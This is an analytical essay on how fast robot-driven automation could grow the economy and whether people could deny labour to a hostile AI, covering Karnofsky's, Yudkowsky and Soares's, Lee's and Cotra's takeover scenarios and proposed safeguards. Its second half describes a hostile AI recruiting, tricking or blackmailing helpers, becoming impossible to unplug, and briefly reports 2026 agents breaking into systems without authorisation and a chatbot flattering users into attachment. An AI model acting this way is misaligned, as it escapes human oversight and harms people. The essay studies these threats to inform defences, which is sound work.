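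For many industries, the condition is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment needed for production. Binder looks for the highest growth rate g at which every industry still gets the inputs it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this growth rate, with far more machinery and metal than today's economy makes and far fewer consumer goods and services.

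With robots at $30,000 each and factories keeping today's hours, the growth rate g is 0.56 a year, and the economy doubles in about 15 months. If factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, g would be 0.79 and the economy would double in ten and a half months. Construction delays and costlier mining lengthen that doubling time to 1.2 years. These figures all assume that the owners reinvest everything. In one of Binder's examples where people consume some of the output, the doubling time is 2.2 years. His "roughly every year" therefore fairly describes how fast the machinery could multiply, but is probably too short for an economy that also feeds and houses people.

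Today's economy grows far more slowly because, in Binder's account, it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. There's little point in building a second factory if nobody is available to work in it. Robots would remove that limit without requiring any new science.

Binder's essay claims that robots and chips costing ten times as much would not significantly slow growth, but in *Part 1* the higher costs lengthen the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years if factories keep today's hours. His estimate of computing costs could also be wrong by more than a factor of ten. He assumes that one $425,000 server can replace about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of 100 either way. If AI needed 100 times as much computing, the servers needed to replace each worker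 would cost about $327,000, more than the cost of ten of his robots.

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year, even with unlimited money. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that starting more factories early can make up for long building times, but conceded he had not investigated in detail.

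Energy is a clearer limit. By Binder's estimate, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Running everything on solar or nuclear power instead would bring the doubling time closer to two years at today's costs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry allows, so the time needed to build power stations would eventually limit growth even if robot factories could be built quickly.

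Even if full automation arrived tomorrow, the yearly doublings would take time to start, because today's factories make too many cars and sofas and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this change, using energy output to measure the size of the economy. If factories keep today's hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and less than two more years to double again. Running the factories at the emergency rate cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, though realistic construction delays raise it to about four.

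In the faster version, there are about 20 million robots by the fourth year. Binder checks this against research by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI trends. The research found that factories might make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Forecasts for 2026 range from Counterpoint's 50,000 humanoids to Bank of America's 90,000. Getting from 50,000 to 10 million a year by 2030 would take seven to eight doublings in four years, which is about the current pace. But that pace gets harder to keep up with each doubling, because a maker that could once buy spare motors from existing suppliers eventually needs new motor factories.

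Another reader asked who would buy all this output, and a commenter replied that arms races and grand ideological projects can absorb any amount of it. Binder makes a similar point about competition, arguing that a country that reinvests everything would soon outproduce one that doesn't. This gives governments a plausible reason to pursue rapid growth, but many countries today invest much less than they could, and their voters prefer spending on pensions.

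### How long a robot takes to repay its price

A company deciding whether to buy robots will care more about how soon they pay for themselves than about input-output tables. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. It would do $720 worth of work a day and pay for itself in 42 days.

The price is realistic. Binder notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times. That comes to about $31,000 each if all its revenue came from humanoids, so the average price was probably somewhat lower. But nobody sells a robot that can do everything a human worker does, 24 hours a day.

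A robot that produced a quarter as much as a person and worked 16 hours a day would do $120 worth of work a day. It would take 250 days to repay its price, before running costs. Power would add perhaps $1.60 a day, since a robot uses about a kilowatt. Human attendants are expensive, at $30 an hour in the table, where they divide their time equally among the robots they look after.

| Output compared with a person's | Hours a day | Running costs included | Days to repay $30,000 |
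|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24 | None | 42 |
| A quarter | 16 | None | 250 |
| A quarter | 16 | Power, and one attendant for ten robots | 426 |
| A quarter | 16 | Power, and one attendant for four robots | Never |

In the last row, each robot does $7.50 worth of work an hour and uses $7.50 worth of an attendant's time, so its owner loses the cost of the electricity. Including repairs would make the results worse in all four rows. A robot's price can therefore matter less than how often it needs help, which makers rarely publish.

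The slow robot may be closer to present reality than the fast one. Agility's Digit moved about 200 crates a day in Georgia. A person could do that in a little over an hour, so the work was worth about $33 a day. At that rate, a $30,000 robot would take about two and a half years to earn back its price. This comparison is rough, because Digit might have moved more crates if the warehouse had had more for it to move.

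Davidson and Hadshar use a similar calculation as their second method. Their robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works three times as many hours as a person and does twice as much per hour. It pays for itself in five months, but they expect doubling the number of robots to take longer, because today's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory. If a factory normally repays its cost over ten years, and robots are to double every year, each robot has to cover ten times as much of that cost. This and the expense of building quickly raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then reduce it to about a year, because they expect AI to replace the engineers whose salaries are part of the price.

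Both examples value the robot's work at today's wages. If robots could do warehouse work, competition among millions of them would lower what warehouses paid for it. The first buyers might recover their money in weeks, but later buyers would wait longer.

### Assumed and observed growth

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job in the economy, including the dexterous ones they currently do badly. *Part 1* argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right.

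The conclusion is fairly solid if the assumption holds, because two quite different methods give doubling times of one to two years, and Binder found similar rates in other wealthy countries. *Part 3* argues that the economy could double in four to eight months, partly by returning to older production methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers but less equipment for each ton of steel, which would be a worthwhile trade if robots made labour almost free.

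None of this makes the assumption more likely to be true, and robots have not yet made production take off. China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Its output of them rose by 29.1 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, while its total industrial output grew by 5.3 per cent, according to Global Times' *China’s value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters* (2026). At that rate, total output would double in about 13 years. Binder's theory allows for such growth, because an economy that still needs workers can't grow much faster than it can find them or make them more productive. Today's growth figures therefore can't confirm the theory.

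### The last task in twenty

Automation may well leave some tasks to people. Suppose an economy has 20 tasks, each with the same number of workers, and machines take over 19 of them. If everyone moves to the remaining task, it has 20 times as many workers as before, so total production can rise at most 20-fold. Binder accepts this limit but doubts that it matters much, because a 20-fold rise is more than four doublings and he expects engineers to have automated the last task by the time production has grown that much.

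The arithmetic is right only if everyone can do the remaining task. If that task is repairing high-voltage equipment and only a quarter of workers can learn it, the limit falls to fivefold. The share of work that people must still do matters even more. If it is one task in five, output can rise only fivefold even when everyone can help, and if it is half the tasks, output can only double.

Economists call such tasks weak links. In a draft paper, Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another. They find that automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

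Speeding up most tasks tenfold raises output less than tenfold, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. If a joiner takes 20 hours to make a table and a machine can do 19 hours of that work ten times as fast, those 19 hours shrink to 1.9. The joiner still needs an hour for the rest, so the table takes 2.9 hours and the workshop makes about seven times as many tables. If the machine can do only half of the work, the table takes 11 hours and output less than doubles.

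Jones and Tonetti also find that a company gains nothing at the moment it hands a task to a machine, because in their model it switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. After ten years, that gap makes the task about a third more productive than if people had kept doing it.

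Binder assumes that every task is automated and works out what follows, while Jones and Tonetti forecast how many tasks machines will have taken over by a given date. They used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation, and warn that this is the weakest part of their results and that their very preliminary numbers will probably change. If machines took over tasks much faster than they have in the past, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce faster growth. The 4 per cent figure is therefore a poor argument against Binder. Weak links are still a good reason to doubt that automating most tasks would produce most of the growth in his scenario.

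### How quickly companies adopt machines

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think that adoption will be slow whatever AI can do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing companies so that people benefit from the products. Electric motors raised factories' productivity very little for about 40 years. Owners first used them to replace a central steam engine, and gained much more once they rearranged factories around small motors on individual machines. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy.

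Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the explosion without preventing it, and that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI would spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like railways, because a system that can do a person's job can fit into a company that already employs people. He points out that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

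Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned that comparison. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the same survey suggested that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. People could start using a chatbot within minutes on a computer they already owned, whereas a robot has to be built, delivered, insured and kept from injuring anyone.

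Binder's argument from competition is a better reply. A new company could build an automated factory instead of rearranging an old one, and Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. If the new factory made goods at half the price, its rivals would have to adopt robots or close, much as factories that kept their steam engines eventually had to switch to electricity or close.

Fast construction does not guarantee that a site's machines will work without people when it opens. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and did not open a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Its engineers spent much of that time finding rare dangers that showed up only on real roads. Robots that work near people would need a similar period of testing in real conditions. A more intelligent AI system might need fewer years of it, but it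 could not do all of its learning in a data centre.

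## Whether people could withhold the labour an AI needs

Until robots can do every job, an AI system acting against people's wishes would need some people to work for it, and they might refuse. Refusals would be a bigger obstacle to running a chip factory than to burning down a warehouse, because the factory needs far more people. Writers who fear a hostile AI mostly accept that it would need human help at first, but they expect it to get that help easily or soon stop needing it.

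### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they were hostile and worked together. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy. Using figures from a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies did well-paid work, they could rent more computers and multiply further.

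Karnofsky needs several more premises to get from a large population of AI copies to a victory. The copies would have to share a goal and act together, including those people relied on for defence. They would have to turn their earnings into buildings, robots and weapons, with help from human allies and from machines they operated remotely. They would also need to run somewhere that nobody could switch them off, or nobody dared to. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* suggests that he may have understated how well they could coordinate, since he seems to picture them working separately or in teams, as people do.

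The number of copies is uncertain. If each one needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that the report's central estimates would give a larger population than his own. A more serious problem is that the copies would add planners but no manual workers. A town with 300 million architects and forty bricklayers can build only as fast as the bricklayers work. The architects could offer higher wages to attract more bricklayers, but people could still turn down the job.

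### Orders from a prison cell

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), consider a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any person, which might need fewer helpers. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the book's website, compares such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI with access to users or the internet could get people to help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or by asking. Yudkowsky and Soares add that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. A clever enough AI could therefore make good use of any robots it took over, and AI companies might give it whole fleets voluntarily.

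The comparison with crime bosses supports part of this. An imprisoned boss can get physical work done for years only by sending messages, even though the state knows who he is and wants him to stop. But he usually built the organisation before his arrest. His men know him, expect him to pay them, and fear what the others will do if they disobey. An AI system would have to start with strangers, which is harder, just as founding a gang from prison is harder than continuing to run one.

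Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Their argument depends on a much stronger premise, that enough intelligence can make up for a shortage of labour. They guess that such a system would take less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new living things, and point out that a tree is a factory that copies itself and makes wood out of air. If an AI could design something similar, it might soon stop needing human workers.

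The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in his newsletter Understanding AI's review of the book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, objects that this prediction conflicts with the book's opening chapters. There Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can reliably predict what a trained AI system will do, because its developers grow it rather than design it. Lee thinks the same is true of living things, so even a superintelligence would have to learn from slow, error-prone experiments. That seems right, but a better designer would need fewer experiments, and nobody knows how few.

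### What computers need from people

Lee has made a more basic objection since 2014, when he wrote for the news site Vox that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises his reasoning. Robots that could do all this work would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them, and so on without end. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells that copy themselves.

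The series need not be endless, because robots with spare parts could repair one another, as doctors treat one another. But making the parts takes factories, mines and chemical plants, so Lee is right that machines would have to take over a very wide range of work.

A reader's comment on a later essay in Understanding AI quotes his list of jobs that few if any robots could do, including repairing overhead power lines and underground cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers. Self-driving lorries have since begun to carry freight in Texas, although people still have to load them.

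An AI system could go without some of these services for much longer than others. Meta reported in 2024 that while it was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software nearly always restarted it without much human help. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of the interruptions. Even if each of these had permanently disabled a chip, only about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year, so a data centre could run for several years before it was seriously short of them. Losing electricity is far more urgent, because a data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for only a day or two before somebody has to deliver more.

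In his review, Lee adds that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He gives the example of Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power. Only governments could enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages. The example is limited because none of these scientists was trying to seize power.

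Lee also expects people to defend themselves with other AI systems, as Barak and Edelman do. A chess player facing an engine can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives him an even chance. Lee's expectation contradicts Karnofsky's premise that the AI systems would act together. People will have very capable helpers if systems from rival companies have different goals, but if the systems cooperate, they will work against people. Neither Lee nor Karnofsky has evidence about how systems that powerful would behave.

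### One task

How much people could achieve by refusing to work depends on how much labour the AI needs from them. It might need them to do a single task, keep an organisation going for years, or run the entire supply chain behind its chips and electricity.

There is already good evidence that an AI can get a single task done. Luna hired painters for its shop by phone, and hundreds of thousands of people on RentAHuman have offered to take jobs from agents. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that brought hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade in Dublin in 2024. People ran the website that announced it, so the model supplied at most the text, but the crowd had no reason to doubt what it read.

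Workers can't refuse to take part in a plot they know nothing about. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that warehouse staff already pack the items software assigns them, and drivers follow the route on their phones. A hostile system that controlled such software would not have to recruit anyone. Someone who is evidently Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how this would lead from traffic jams to taking over the world. The reader answered that an AI could do plenty of damage without going that far.

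Both are partly right. Software can get people to do routine work for a purpose they would reject, but it can't easily get anything else from them. For example, a warehouse can ship only what it stocks, and its owner will eventually notice if goods are shipped without payment.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took actions nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' systems. These all took place on computer networks, so they are poor evidence about physical work.

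### An organisation that lasts

In another reply to readers, evidently also his, Lee imagines a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asks how it would build an army. He answers that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the head of the company and learn what the factory was for. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. To build on a deserted island, the AI would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

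The more people a harmful project involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who works on the project, or sells it supplies, has a 1 per cent chance of recognising what it is and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is then 90 per cent with ten people, 37 per cent with a hundred, and less than one in 20,000 with a thousand. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the authorities may ignore a report. But a large project also has to pay many people, and banks keep records that investigators can examine long afterwards.

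The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a counterexample. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. They worked for their own government in wartime, which could also stop local officials from asking questions. So a large workforce can remain ignorant for years if it trusts whoever is in charge. An AI system acting alone would lack that kind of backing, unlike one that a company or government had openly put in charge of its factories. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them.

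Some people might also help a hostile AI knowingly. Karnofsky expects it to win allies through threats, or by promising to treat them well once it is in power. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the reaction when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Many users demanded the model back, although it had done nothing to recruit them beyond flattering them. OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then withdrew it again in February 2026. The protests show real attachment, but these users only wanted a chatbot they liked, and complaining online takes far less commitment than working in secret for years.

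Lee appears to have underestimated this attachment. In a comment under another Understanding AI essay, someone who seems to be Lee wrote that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, so an AI with no friends would be at a huge disadvantage. AI systems have since outperformed professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. Lee also argued that if a stranger kept asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would realise something was wrong and tell the employees to stop talking. A reader doubted this because large organisations still fall for fraudulent emails.

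No AI system is known to have built an organisation and kept it running against its owner's wishes. The closest tests are the shop and the café, and Andon Labs wanted both to continue. Even so, Luna's employees had to remind it of things it had forgotten. A system that managed people this badly would struggle to hold together a group that also had to keep a secret, though later models may do better.

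### Chips and power

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what it would take for AI to need no people. If every human suddenly died, a self-sufficient population of AI systems could keep copying itself indefinitely. At first it might make its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same computers. Eventually robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them, and build data centres and power stations, while repairing everything that already existed. Yamakawa (2024) likewise treats the ability to maintain oneself in the physical world as fundamentally different from intelligence.

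By this definition, an AI's ability to do the work is not enough. Suppose an AI could operate repair robots well, but people still did all the repairs to the power grid. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the electricity failed.

An AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so a system with any foresight would have a reason to wait. That reason does not protect people against lesser disasters. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while they still depended on people for physical work.

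History gives some support to this. In German-occupied countries during the Second World War, most people kept the railways and power stations running because their own families needed food and heat. Workers in a world under AI control would face the same choice, since a power station that supplies a data centre also supplies hospitals. Engineers could disconnect only the data centre, but by then the hospitals may depend on it too. *Un-unpluggability* includes a contributor's prediction that people will come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off will be unthinkable, even if everyone says there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI will lead to human extinction.

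In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She and Lee debated this forecast later that year in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

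Lee's doubts come partly from watching simple robots spread slowly. Six years earlier he had written about Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human attendants and thin profits slowed their spread.

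He also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs, and much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook.

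Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems to do these workers' jobs, because chips are so profitable. Lee wasn't sure that replacing the workers would be so profitable, since they may not be what limits a factory's output. Cotra's reply also depends on companies training the systems while the workers are still around to learn from. She added that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. That would take time, but chips fail slowly, which suggests that a system with reliable electricity might have several years.

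Today's AI systems are nowhere near self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that they depend on tens of millions of people, and expects the number to fall as robots take over more of the work. Shipments of humanoids have been doubling about every six months, though few of those robots do useful work yet. In the debate, she asked whether millions of robots and a few thousand unskilled people, with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears, might be enough to sustain AI well before full self-sufficiency. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society of willing people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thought it would need far more than thousands of people, because the remaining jobs would be scattered. A mine in Chile whose robots could do 99 per cent of the work would still need someone in Chile to do the rest.

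If AI depended on 30 million workers and robots took over 99 per cent of their hours, the remaining hours would fill only 300,000 full-time jobs. But if that work were spread over a million sites, and each needed somebody there in case a machine jammed, it would take a million people, who would spend most of the day waiting.

Cotra thinks a fall in the number of people an AI needs would matter long before that number reached zero. A system that needed a million people would have trouble forcing all of them to work, but one that needed a few hundred might find enough who were willing or could be coerced. Lee expects the number to fall slowly, because specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job are cheaper than humanoids that can do all of it. Employers would then have a good reason to keep hiring people for the rest. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids multiplied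 quickly, even if they had poor hands, since people could adapt equipment to them, for example by making knobs bigger.

### Checks on hiring and on robots

Governments could make it easier for people to refuse by ensuring they know who is hiring them. A website that lets AI agents post jobs could verify that a person or company is legally responsible for each agent, and show the worker who that is. Many companies that make DNA to order already check their customers as well as the sequences they ask for. But those companies have few customers, mostly professionals. Similar checks for every odd job would inconvenience someone who only wants a fence painted, and would create large stores of personal data. Governments could reserve the strictest checks for jobs involving large sums or dangerous materials.

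Robots need access control, so that only people and programs with permission can give them commands. They also need an emergency stop that a person nearby can use whatever the AI is doing. The stop is most dependable when the button cuts power to the motors without relying on the AI's software, as on many factory robots. A walking robot is harder to stop safely because it falls over when its motors lose power, so it may have to sit down first.

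A reader of Understanding AI proposed the stricter rule that repair robots take commands only from an on-site operator, who could control up to ten of them. The reader thought this would still be economical, though that depends on how much work each robot does. Another reader replied that the rule would have to apply worldwide, and that inspectors could recognise a robot with human dexterity more easily than one with an internet connection. The second reader suggested banning robots with human dexterity, and accepted that this would have a huge economic cost.

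Companies could also keep records of who authorised an agent, what it ordered and who carried out the work. These would help investigators find the person responsible and connect orders that seem ordinary on their own. The European Union's new rules on machinery, due to apply from January 2027, require some such records, including a five-year log of changes to a machine's safety software. Records of work orders would reveal a lot about the workers, so the law would have to limit who could read them.

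Lee would go further and not let AI control weapons or other key infrastructure. He thinks this is better than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. One reader objected that such limits would hurt the economy far more than making AI systems want what people want, if researchers can work out how. But companies could do both, and the limits would still help if the research failed. Cotra warns against waiting for AI to become self-sufficient before introducing such measures.

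In the debate, she also called for a detailed map of everything that keeps AI running, from power stations to chip factories, with a count of the people it depends on. Researchers could repeat the count as robots spread to see how much of this protection was left. Neither she nor Lee could say how many people AI depends on today.
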